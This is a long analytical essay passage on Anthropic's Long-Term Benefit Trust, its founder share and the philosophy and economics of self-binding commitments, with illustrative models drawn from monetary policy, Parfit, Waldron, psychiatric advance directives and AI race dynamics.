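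This is an important exception to the usual description of the Trust as controlling a majority of the board. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors. If the trustees and the founders disagree, each side has three directors, and a seventh director whom both sides accepted has the deciding vote. That may be a sensible way to settle disputes, but it gives the Trust much less power than it would have if it chose four directors itself.

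### What the trustees can and cannot do

Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a new model and the trustees think it needs three more months of testing. The trustees cannot order a delay, because the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can ask the company for information, advise the directors, and replace directors they think are neglecting the company's mission. The board can then instruct the managers to wait.

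The trustees can do this only if they find out about the problem in time. Morley and colleagues describe a broad right to request information, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or to avoid work clearly out of proportion to its value to the Trust. The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major steps. Loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

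The trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive. Two weeks after OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, and would not gain that power when it had all its seats. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reaches the same conclusion about the powers described in the prospectus. But boards can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could elect directors willing to do it.

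Anthropic's investors and customers liked this limit. TIME reports that when they asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, he told them it could not. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap she could imagine it happening there.

The extra step has advantages for safety as well as for investors. OpenAI's directors removed Altman at a single meeting, and almost all the staff then threatened to leave. Trustees who must first persuade or replace directors have more time to find out whether the staff will support them. But the delay also gives the founders time to organise against the trustees, and it may be too long when a risky release is only days away.

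### A delegate with other priorities

Unlike Ulysses' crew, who had one simple order, Anthropic's trustees have to use their judgment, because nobody could write down in 2023 which models would be too dangerous in 2026. This makes the Trust a case of delegation, in which someone hands a future decision to another person who will decide differently. The economist Kenneth Rogoff explained in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) why someone might choose a delegate with different priorities.

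Rogoff's example is a government that wants low inflation and high employment. Workers agree their wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, the government can raise employment with a little surprise inflation, which makes labour cheaper for employers. But the workers know this and ask for higher wages from the start. The country ends up with higher inflation and, on average, no extra jobs. Rogoff proposed giving control of monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does.

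A simplified version of his model shows how far to go. Let k be how much the government would like to raise employment above its normal level. Suppose that the public's loss is

(employment − k)² + inflation²

where both are measured from their normal levels. The public therefore gives the two goals equal weight. The banker multiplies the inflation term by w. Average inflation is then k/w, so a banker who cares twice as much about inflation produces half as much of it. The price is that she does less to protect jobs when something unexpected happens, such as a jump in the price of oil. She lets a fraction w/(1 + w) of the shock fall on employment.

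With invented values (k = 2 and shocks with a variance of 16), the results are:

| Banker's weight on inflation, w | Average inflation | Part of a shock that hits jobs | Public's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as the public's) | 2 | 1/2 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 3/4 | 14.4 |
| No limit (only inflation matters) | 0 | All of it | 20.0 |

The public does best with a central banker who is somewhat stricter about inflation than it is, but appointing one who cares only about inflation is worse than not delegating at all. For the same reason, a founder who worries about her own later judgment should look for trustees who give safety more weight than she will, but who would still approve a useful model that is reasonably safe.

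The comparison is imperfect. Rogoff's government is tempted to create surprise inflation because it really would benefit once wages were fixed, not because it has become greedy or confused. Appointing a delegate works by changing what workers expect, so they have to know about the appointment. Anthropic's trustees could restrain a founder whose judgment had changed even if nobody outside the company had heard of them.

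It is also unclear how much the trustees' priorities differ from the founders'. Governments can pick a central banker with a long record of opposing inflation. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but someone without a stake may still be relaxed about AI risk. One early trustee was Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. The current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. The trustees added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that they added Stubbs, a physicist, that October.

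After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. He means this as a criticism, although Rogoff's result is a reason to want trustees with broad interests. Morley and colleagues write that the trustees must make sure the company pursues profit and its mission together, so the Trust's purpose does not require them to put safety first.

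The directors whom the trustees elect can also own shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, had 9,410 shares, and that a charitable fund he set up was considering buying up to $300 million worth in the offering. Liddell, a former White House official, was considering a purchase of $3 million. He and Narasimhan are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. These sums may not matter much to either Hastings or Liddell, but Anthropic took care to keep the trustees free of a financial stake and then allowed one for directors, who are closer to the company's decisions.

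### How the founder share works

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of the prospectus for Anthropic's listing, all now public. In the first draft, the Trust elected a majority of the board and the founders had no special share. A later draft added one share of Class F stock, which belongs to a company called Founder LLC. The founders gain no income from it, but its voting weight adjusts so that it always has 50.1 per cent of the general vote, however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues.

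The founders also own Class A ordinary shares. Financial Express puts each founder's holding at about 3.2 per cent of Class A after the offering, or roughly 22 per cent for all seven. If they had only these shares, the other holders could easily outvote them and remove Dario and Daniela Amodei from the board. The special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and their own shares add 1.6 per cent each, for a total of about 61 per cent. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders cannot swing an election "regardless of how they vote".

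Each continuing founder has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the share, and a majority normally decides. Four of the seven can therefore outvote Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the founder share generally follows the public's vote. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split evenly over a proposal. If 70 per cent of the Class A votes favour it, 70 per cent of the founder share's votes count in favour too, and the proposal passes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, this rule requires a quorum, and some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders.

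The share has no fixed end date. Once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without paying for it. Reuters' *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, reported that founders would have to keep a minimum number of shares for the arrangement to continue. So up to four founders could leave or sell most of their shares without ending it, and the remaining three would control the majority vote.

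After the share expires, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the founders now choose, and the Trust will keep its own seats if it still exists. The board will also split into three groups that serve three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors in one year. Thezvi expects the Trust to run the company from then on. He expects this to happen only after the period in which Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world, when the Trust's power would matter less.

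### Who can undo the Trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the Trust. The trustees could agree to a change with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without asking the trustees. The lawyers called this last way a failsafe that protected stockholders against the trustees, and critics have called it a kill switch.

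The required majority grew over time. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) puts it at 85 per cent of the voting power from November 2025, though the site used an AI model to check this figure. That threshold lets anyone with more than 15 per cent of the votes block a change. The founders' ordinary shares alone would have been enough, if the rule counted them.

In October 2026, loops found no such power in the charter. Class T could be turned into ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That seems to conflict with the lawyers' statement that the charter and the trust agreement used the same rules for amendments. Anthropic may have removed the override when it amended the charter in September 2026, or loops may have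 missed it.

Some form of the power survived the listing, but different people now hold it. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the Trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. In the same report, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School describes a slightly different danger. He thinks the founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' control rights during a dispute over safety. Thezvi also writes that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

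These accounts agree that the founders must take part, but they leave open whose support the founders also need. The answer makes a large difference:

| Who must approve besides the founders | What the founders would still need |
|---|---|
| A majority of all general votes, including the founder share | Nothing, since the share has 50.1 per cent |
| A majority of Class A | About 28 per cent of Class A, on top of their own 22 per cent |
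| A majority of the employees' special stock | The support of staff who hold it |

The first possibility is the least likely, because nobody would need to warn about an alliance with the employees if the founders could act alone. The third fits what Tallarita and thezvi describe. Anthropic's employees other than the co-founders receive Class E stock, which carries voting rights only on limited matters. The Information reported that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues.

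Employees might well help the founders. NPR estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, and many would lose money if the trustees delayed an important model. OpenAI's staff had much less at stake when they helped bring Altman back. However, thezvi reports that employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. These votes therefore go mainly to people who will give some of the money away, though they may still want their charities to receive more.

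According to NPR, any single founder can block the dissolution of the Trust. This protects the trustees from investors, who can no longer remove them without the founders' help. It protects the trustees from the founders only if at least one founder still supports the Trust. If each founder had an even chance of turning against the Trust, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would do so would be less than 1 per cent. But they have worked together for years, own similar stakes and face the same rivals. If they always changed their minds together, the chance would be 50 per cent.

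The founders may be able to weaken the Trust without dissolving it. They could use the nominating committee to reject the trustees' candidate for the seventh seat, or to stop the trustees from removing a director who had come to side with the founders. The trustees would then keep all their formal rights but have only three dependable votes on a board of seven. But once the board votes to delay a model, the founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to reverse the decision directly, because running the company is the board's job.

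Several things must therefore go right for the Trust to stop a corrupted decision. Suppose that the Trust's three directors oppose the decision 80 per cent of the time, that the seventh director then joins them half the time, and that the Trust survives the resulting dispute 80 per cent of the time. The probability that the Trust stops the decision is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. In the earlier invented example of the founder's rule, this raises the threshold for binding from 12 per cent to about 15 per cent. A founder who was fairly worried about her own judgment would still want the Trust, but would have good reason to strengthen the seventh seat first.

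The release might also matter even if no one uses it, because trustees who know that the founders and staff could remove them may avoid electing directors who would provoke a fight. Outsiders would see a trust working smoothly with the company, just as they would if the trustees simply agreed with the founders.

### Do people in politics bind themselves?

The Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip objected to Elster's early work, arguing that people in politics try to bind others, not themselves. By the time of his 2000 book, Elster had largely come to agree. A group that writes a constitution often wants to restrain its opponents or later generations, and may call this self-restraint because it sounds better. A society also has no equivalent of Ulysses's crew, who could not hear the Sirens, since everyone who might enforce the constitution belongs to the society it is meant to restrain.

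A company's constitution invites the same suspicion. To test it, one can ask whose options each arrangement took away.

The Trust mostly limited investors' options. Anthropic created it while raising money, and investors who put billions into a company normally expect to choose some of its directors. If the Trust had not received those seats, investors would probably have claimed several of them as the founders sold more stock. The founders kept two seats and chose the first trustees. Their lawyers described the design as a way to commit the company to safety while it took investors' money, which supports Seip's argument.

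But the founders gave up some control too. Many of the largest investors, including strategic partners such as Google and Amazon, could not have taken the board seats because they hold shares without ordinary voting rights. With friendly common stockholders behind them, the founders might have kept a majority of the board for years. Instead, they let trustees choose a growing number of directors and kept no right to dismiss the trustees. If the trustees ever elect directors who stop a release that all seven founders want, the founders will have been bound by their own earlier decision, whatever they intended when they made it.

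The founder share is much easier to classify because it fails Elster's test that self-binding must remove at least one option. After the listing, the seven founders as a group could do everything they could have done as ordinary shareholders and could also outvote everyone else. The share limits investors, who can no longer elect a director or pass a proposal when the founders agree to oppose them.

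The share restrains individual founders, since Dario Amodei cannot use it without at least three of the others. The Straits Times contrasts this with Musk's power at SpaceX. If Amodei alone began to reason badly about safety, his co-founders could vote against him. They would protect less well against a mistake that all the founders find attractive, such as the belief that humanity will be safer if Anthropic stays ahead of its rivals.

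The other reply is that binding investors can be a way of binding oneself. A founder who expects to give in to shareholders who threaten her position can remove that temptation by taking away their power to threaten her. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives an example of such pressure from the law professor Stavros Gadinis. When Musk offered a very high price for Twitter in 2022, its directors' duty to shareholders required them to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors can also consider the public, and a bidder would have to win over the founders and the Trust.

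This reply works if the founders mainly feared shareholder pressure, and the order of events suggests they did in 2026. They already had a trust that could restrain them, and as the listing approached they added a voting share that protected them from public shareholders.

Seip's remark therefore describes the founder share well but the Trust only partly. The two arrangements also affect each other. In 2023, a large majority of stockholders could undo the Trust, and the founders were only some of those stockholders. According to NPR, undoing it now requires every founder's agreement. Investors have lost a way to free the company from its trustees, and the founders' consent now matters most if the founders themselves want to be free of them.

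## Whether the later judgment is corrupted or better informed

Suppose that in 2028 all seven of Anthropic's founders want to release a model, but the directors whom the trustees elected refuse. The founders will know far more about AI by then than they did when they created the Trust in 2023, which is a reason to let them decide. One reason not to is that they will probably also have more to gain from the release.

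Corrupted judgment and better-informed judgment can feel the same to a founder, because both give her what seem to be good reasons. Ulysses did not have this problem, because Circe had already told him what happens to men who go to the Sirens, however wise the song makes them feel. Nobody can tell a founder as reliably which of her future reasons will be bad.

It helps to put numbers on it. Suppose a founder has promised not to release a model unless it is safe, and before the final tests her colleagues put the chance that it is safe at 60 per cent. If it is safe, the results will convince her 80 per cent of the time. If it is dangerous, she will still talk herself into a release 50 per cent of the time. She now announces that she is convinced. Her colleagues should put the chance that the model is safe at

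(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.71

Her opinion is therefore only weak evidence. If she would talk herself into releasing a dangerous model only 10 per cent of the time, her opinion would raise the figure to 92 per cent. If she would do so 80 per cent of the time, the figure would stay at 60 per cent, and her colleagues would learn nothing from her opinion, however much she knew about the technology. Her knowledge makes her opinion informative only to the extent that she would have reached the opposite conclusion about a dangerous model.

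### The young Russian

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a man who tries to settle this question in advance. He is a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only if his wife consents. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her, which he does in middle age. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and should regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self".

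Most people would say the Russian can release his wife from her promise. As Parfit notes, we usually think someone of sound mind can waive any promise made to them, whatever it says. He compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The usual exception is clouded judgment. If you make a friend promise never to give you cigarettes, she can refuse when you beg for one, because addiction is affecting your judgment. Parfit treats Odysseus at the mast as the same kind of case. But the Russian has simply stopped being a socialist, and his wife does not think his judgment is clouded.

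She can still refuse if she thinks she made the promise to someone else. On Parfit's view, a person's identity over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character, and when these weaken enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. The wife loved and married the young man, and she may feel that her middle-aged husband can no more release her from her promise to the young man than he could if the young man were dead.

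In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) uses this argument to defend the later self. Parfit also thinks it plausible that people can bind only themselves by a promise. Beck replies that if the middle-aged landowner really is someone else, then the young man gave away another person's land, because he was entitled to sign away only what his own self would inherit.

Perhaps neither self has a good claim. Beck points out that the wife has also aged by about twenty years, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be the woman who promised. If enough of her earlier self survives for part of the duty to remain, then enough of her husband's probably survives for him to keep part of his right to release her. Beck thinks it is "anybody's guess" whether the two cancel out.

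Instead of choosing between the two selves, we can ask about the people the decision affects, such as the peasants. For AI, this is the better question. A patient who refuses treatment is mostly deciding about his own life, so it matters which version of him has the right to decide. A dangerous model would mostly harm other people, and neither the earlier nor the later founder has a special right to expose them to it. It matters more which of her judgments is likely to be correct.

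The founder's case also differs from the Russian's because he lost his ideals, whereas she may care about safety as much as before and sincerely believe that the model is safe. Her colleagues then can't claim to be loyal to an idealist she no longer is, because they disagree with her only about the evidence.

### Waldron's objection

Jeremy Waldron thought that self-binding loses its justification in disagreements of this kind. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he imagines Bridget, who has wavered for years between different religious views. She settles on faith in a personal God, locks up her library of theological books and gives the key to a friend, telling the friend never to return it. A few months later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. By refusing, the friend would take one side in an argument that Bridget is having with herself, whereas a friend who keeps a drinker's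 car keys protects him from a failure he himself recognises.

Waldron criticized the idea that a nation binds itself when it adopts a constitution and lets judges strike down laws. Kis sets out Waldron's reasoning in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) before disputing it. Ulysses was lucid when he gave his order and expected to be out of his mind later, but a parliament can disagree with the constitution's framers without being out of its mind, since people disagree about justice in good faith all the time. The crew also had exact instructions, whereas judges must interpret abstract principles and so use their own judgment. Waldron accepted that voters can panic but thought a compulsory delay would deal with that.

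Much of this applies to founders. Researchers who have no shares in any AI company disagree about how dangerous the next models will be, so a founder who changes her mind may only have moved from one reasonable opinion to another. Trustees have to interpret their instructions, as judges do. Delay is less useful to a founder than to a nation in a panic, because her financial interest will still be there in six months. But because that pressure is permanent, it is also harder to treat her later opinion as a temporary lapse in judgment.

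Kis replies that binding can be justified without assuming a lucid earlier self and a clouded later one. Some ways of deciding produce correct decisions more often than others, even if everyone involved is rational and well-meaning, and that is reason enough to commit to the better one. A founder can make the same argument without claiming to be wiser today than she will be in 2028. She only has to believe that someone without shares, looking at the same test results, will be right more often than she will be on her own. The experiments on self-serving bias give her good reason to believe this.

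Whether a safety judgment falls on Waldron's side therefore depends on what the founder tries to make permanent. If she rules that no model above a certain size may ever be released, she is locking up the library, because later research could give her good reasons to disagree. If she rules that an outsider must check the evidence before any release, she can still change her mind, and only has to convince the outsider before acting on it.

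How much an outsider can help also depends on the kind of question. An outsider can test whether a model helps an untrained person through the steps of making a pathogen. But how much risk the public should accept in exchange for better medicines is partly a question of values, so the outsider's answer may be less self-interested than the founder's without being any better.

### What patients say, and who certifies the trigger

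People with bipolar disorder can compare their judgment when well with their judgment when ill, because they have experienced both. In late 2017, a British charity emailed a survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people with the diagnosis completed it. Gergel and colleagues asked them whether it was a good idea for an advance care plan to stand even if the person who wrote it no longer agreed with it during an episode. 77 per cent said yes, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent said no.

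Of the 463 supporters who explained themselves clearly, 411 justified binding by saying that illness distorts their thinking, and only 58 mentioned practical benefits, such as making sure that they got treatment. Most supporters described the change in their thinking as a distinct shift that they recognised from earlier episodes.

Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 26 said that their thinking when ill was still valid. One wrote that they enjoyed mania and got important things done during it, and that psychiatrists would not believe this. That is close to Waldron's objection, and it comes from someone who has been both ill and well. About half the opponents raised practical problems, such as people changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the plan.

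The survey probably overstates support. Fewer than 6 per cent of those who received it replied, and the question opened by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea. But many supporters knew from experience what they were requesting. Of those who gave reasons, 36 per cent had been detained for treatment, against 25 per cent of the opponents. Hindley, Stephenson and colleagues (2019), in *Why have I not been told about this?*, analysed the same survey and found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services.

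Patients who sign Ulysses contracts are credible because they have recovered from earlier episodes and can judge whether the clinicians were right to overrule them. A founder has had no earlier episodes to learn from, and she may never again have nothing at stake. The nearest substitute is to write down what she expects of each model before its release and check later whether her mistakes tended towards releasing too soon.

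Under Dutch law, people other than the patient certify that a trigger has been met. A patient of at least 16 writes the directive with a clinician, and an independent physician confirms that he is competent to do so. He must describe the circumstances in which treatment should start, the treatment itself, how long it may last and when it must stop. According to a consultation document on Internetconsultatie.nl, clinicians cannot act on the directive alone. They need an authorisation based on it, and a judge has to decide whether the circumstances the patient described have arisen. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the ordinary route to such an authorisation, in which an independent psychiatrist examines the patient, a public prosecutor petitions the court, and the judge rules.

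Each of these people checks the others, which takes time. A three-country comparison, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, reports that the Dutch procedure can take four weeks or more, although a crisis can develop within days. For a separate Dutch study with the same main title, researchers interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start at once, but the authorisation, which should have taken three days, still came late.

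It was hard to tell when the trigger had been met. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she found it hard to say where that ended and illness began. Another said that her sister once phoned the clinic to warn that the patient was getting ill. The staff answered that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. The sister had recognized the illness because she had seen it happen before, and within weeks it was clear that she was right. An independent assessor therefore also needs to know what to look for. But patients found that they could write more exact directives after each episode.

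### Commitment against flexibility

Economists have worked out how much freedom to leave a later self who will be both better informed and more tempted. The standard model comes from Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos, in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). A person will receive some income and divide it between spending, c, and saving, k. Before choosing, she will learn how badly she needs the money, perhaps because her boiler has broken. Call this need θ (theta). Nobody else can verify it. Today she wants her later self to maximise

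θU(c) + W(k)

where U is the value of spending and W the value of saving. When the time comes, present bias will make her maximise θU(c) + βW(k) instead, with β below 1.

Dividing the second expression by β shows that a biased person with a need of θ spends exactly as an unbiased person with a need of θ/β would. If β is 0.8 and her need is 1, she spends as if it were 1.25. An observer who sees only her spending therefore can't tell whether she is biased with a small need or unbiased with a larger one.

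Today she can decide which choices to leave open. The three economists showed that under fairly general conditions she should set a minimum amount of saving and leave herself free above it. The people who want to save less than the minimum are a mixture of the needy and the tempted, and no rule based on what they say can separate them. The best she can do is to allow everyone in that group the spending that suits their average need. The group starts at a need of t, where

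average need among people with needs of t or more = t/β

Suppose that her income is £900, and that an unbiased person would spend the fraction θ/(1 + θ) of it, which is what logarithmic values of U and W imply. Her need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best minimum then depends on her bias:

| β | Minimum saving | Chance that the minimum constrains her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | None needed | 0% |
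| 0.8 | £400 | 50% |
| 0.6 | £434 | 86% |
| 0.5 | £450 | 100% |

When her bias is mild, the rule leaves her a good deal of freedom but sometimes stops her spending as much as she should. If β is 0.8 and her need turns out to be 1.5, she should spend £540 but can spend only £500. When β falls to 0.5, her later choice is so unreliable that she should save £450 whatever she learns.

A minimum is the best rule only if needs do not become rarer too quickly as they get larger. With β at 0.5, the likelihood of a need can fall by no more than 3 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in its size, at least up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. If it falls faster, she may do better to forbid some intermediate amounts of spending as well, so that she must choose between spending modestly and spending a lot.

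For a founder, saving corresponds to testing. She will learn how urgent a release is, but she will also be tempted to underweight later harm. Under the model, she should commit to a minimum testing period and stay free to test for longer. This works because her bias is known to be toward testing too little.

It also makes the question of sincerity less important. A founder who knows the true urgency but gives later harm only 80 per cent of its proper weight will choose the same testing period as one who weighs everything properly but sincerely overestimates the urgency by 25 per cent. Her earlier self can therefore set the minimum period without knowing which she will become. But she does need to know roughly how large the error will be, and people are bad at predicting that.

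### Rules that are costly to break

A minimum rule treats everyone with an urgent need the same, including the few whose need is extreme. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann offered a remedy in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). She started from Rogoff's central banker, who keeps inflation low but does too little for jobs after a large shock. Lohmann let the government overrule the banker if it accepted a penalty, and showed that the best penalty is above zero but not prohibitive.

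In Lohmann's model, the government would like more inflation in quiet times, but not enough to accept the consequences of overruling the banker, so she follows her own judgment. After a large shock the government would be willing to overrule her. She knows this and gives it just enough of what it wants to prevent that, so it never overrules her. An escape clause can therefore have a large effect on decisions even if nobody uses it.

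A small example compares the options for a founder with β = 0.5. Nine times out of ten, the release is the familiar one that brings 10 units at once and causes 16 units of harm later, so it is worth −6 but feels like +2 on the day. One time in ten, the new model repairs a dangerous fault in a model that customers already use. Releasing it brings 10 units at once and prevents 20 units of harm later, so it is worth +30 and feels like +20. The founder can leave herself free, forbid all releases, or forbid them unless she accepts a penalty on the day.

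| Arrangement | When she releases | Average value, judged today |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | Always | −2.4 |
| Fixed rule | Never | 0 |
| Override costing 1 | Always | −3.4 |
| Override costing 5 | Only for the repair | +2.5 |
| Override costing 25 | Never | 0 |

An override penalty of 5 is best because it is larger than the temptation to override in ordinary cases (2) but smaller than the pull to override in a real emergency (20). A penalty of 1 is worse than having no rule, since she incurs it every time and releases the model anyway.

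The price also has to allow for errors in her self-knowledge. If β turns out to be 0.25, an ordinary release will feel like +6, so she will pay the 5 units every time and the average value will fall to −7.4. A price of 10 would have worked with either β and made the rule worth +2.0. If her estimate of β was right, the higher price lowers the rule's value by half a unit.

Real penalties could include publishing her reasons, giving up shares or resigning within a year. Whichever she chooses has to affect her personally and, because of her present bias, soon.

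A penalty for overriding the rule can separate good reasons from bad ones only if the bad ones feel weaker. Suppose the founder sometimes mistakes an ordinary release for an urgent repair. The release then seems worth +20 to her, and she will accept any penalty she would accept in a real emergency. With a penalty of 5, the override becomes worse than the fixed rule once she makes this mistake in more than about a quarter of ordinary cases. If she makes it in half of them, the average value is about −2.5.

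An outside reviewer can make the arrangement worthwhile. If the reviewer approves every real emergency and rejects four out of five false ones, and the founder pays only when the release goes ahead, the average value rises to about +1.5. The reviewer can catch mistakes the founder doesn't notice, so the price only has to deter temptation she can feel.

### Which triggers a founder can trust

The trigger for an exception must be something other people can observe. If the exception depends on something only the founder can see, such as her sense that a release is urgent, she can claim it whenever she is tempted. A founder who relies on resolute choice has only triggers that she alone can see.

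She should also fix the trigger before she knows what she stands to lose from it. If she sets the passing mark after seeing the score, she is like the students who read the Texas lawsuit with a side already chosen. Someone who does not share her interest should judge whether the condition holds, because even when a test is exact, people can still argue about whether it was run properly.

Few of the triggers that founders have used or might use meet all of these conditions:

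| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Fixed in advance? | Who judges it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder decides that a model is too dangerous | No | No | The founder |
| DeepMind builds artificial general intelligence (the reported 2014 agreement) | Only if they agree on what the term means | Yes, but vaguely | Nobody publicly named |
| A like-minded rival will probably succeed within two years (OpenAI's Charter) | Hardly | Yes | OpenAI |
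| An outside laboratory finds that the model can do a named dangerous task | Yes | Yes | The laboratory |
| Six months have passed since training ended | Yes | Yes | Anyone |

A calendar date is the most trustworthy trigger in the table because no one can influence when it arrives, but it is also the crudest because it applies equally to a harmless model and a lethal one. A named test measures something closer to the danger, though it can go out of date as models and attacks change.

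A founder can keep a precise trigger up to date by delaying the effect of her amendments. For example, she could rewrite the test at any time, but the new version would apply only to models whose training starts at least a year later. Anything she has learned will still be true in a year, but an amendment prompted by one valuable model's failure will come too late to help her release that model. This follows Strotz's advice about choices between distant dates, and the long delay allows for the early shifts in preference that Ainslie describes. The delay offers less protection if the founder expects to profit from every future model, so she would still need an outsider's consent to weaken the test.

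The founder needs judges who know the models well, whom she cannot dismiss, and who can decide quickly enough, since a ruling that arrives four weeks after the release is useless. Someone unfamiliar with the technology may miss the kind of thing the patient's sister noticed. A laboratory that depends on the company for most of its income may be as biased as the auditors who imagined that the company had hired them. The founder should also say what happens if the judges do not answer in time, because if silence counts as permission, she has a reason to send them the evidence late.

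Exceptions need as much care as the rule. A founder can write down in advance that she may release a model early to repair a dangerous fault in one already in use, let outside judges confirm that the fault exists, and accept a penalty herself for using the exception. An exception based on what rivals do, like the one in Anthropic's safety policy, is harder to trust if the company itself decides how close those rivals are.

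## Binding one company while its rivals stay free

If Ulysses had steered for the Sirens' meadow, he and his crew would have died, but sailors elsewhere would have been no worse off. A catastrophe caused by one AI company, however, could harm all the others and the public. A founder can bind herself and keep her commitment, and a rival can still cause the disaster she was trying to avoid.

The founder's rule counted the whole loss, L, as something her restraint would prevent, which is too much if rivals are building similar models.

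### Two companies and one catastrophe

Suppose two companies are each about to train a dangerous new model. (The numbers here are invented.) If both proceed, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. If one stops, the chance is still 9 per cent, because the other builds much the same model. If both stop, it falls to 2 per cent.

The founder of one company counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, whoever causes it. Stopping alone would cost her 30 units, because customers and researchers would move to the rival. Stopping together would cost her only 10, since neither company would fall behind the other. If she carried on while the rival stopped, she would gain 20. Her expected losses are:

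| | Rival proceeds | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| She proceeds | 100 | 90 − 20 = 70 |
| She stops | 90 + 30 = 120 | 20 + 10 = 30 |

If the rival proceeds, she does better by proceeding too, and she can think so without her judgment being corrupted. A founder with no shares would reach the same answer if she thought the 30 units were a real loss, perhaps because the company's revenue pays for safety research. But the profits come from the same revenue, so a founder who wants them can easily overstate the value of the research.

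If the rival stops, she would rather stop too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies do best if both stop, and each is willing to stop once it is sure the other will. Commentators more often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leaders of American AI companies as agreeing that a slowdown may soon be necessary and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The example would become a prisoner's dilemma if carrying on alone were worth more than 60 units instead of 20. The founder would then need more than good evidence about her rival, because each company would want to break the deal even if it knew the other was keeping it.

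Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, rejects both descriptions in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat anyone else's pause as an opportunity. In the example, he may have in mind a rival who thinks the danger is only a tenth as large. That rival expects to lose 10 units if both companies proceed and 12 if both stop. He prefers that both proceed, so the founder has no agreement to offer him. Only a law or a change in his view of the danger would stop him.

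### When stopping alone still pays

Her decision changes if stopping might persuade the rival to follow. Let a be the chance that it does. Her expected loss from stopping is then

30a + 120(1 − a)

which is below 100 if a is more than about 22 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument, that racing makes opponents likelier to race and so is not in a company's or a country's own interest. A founder who takes her rival's present behaviour as fixed would miss this effect.

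However, nobody can measure a. A founder should stop if they estimate it at 30 per cent but carry on if they estimate it at 15 per cent. The experiments on self-serving judgment suggest that a founder with a model ready to sell will find the lower figure more convincing.

A pause could also lead a regulator to make both companies stop, and the calculation is the same. Karnofsky doubts a pause would have this effect now. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after supporting a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that paused on such inconclusive evidence would probably seem to be raising a false alarm, although he accepts that pausing to sound the alarm might one day be the best option.

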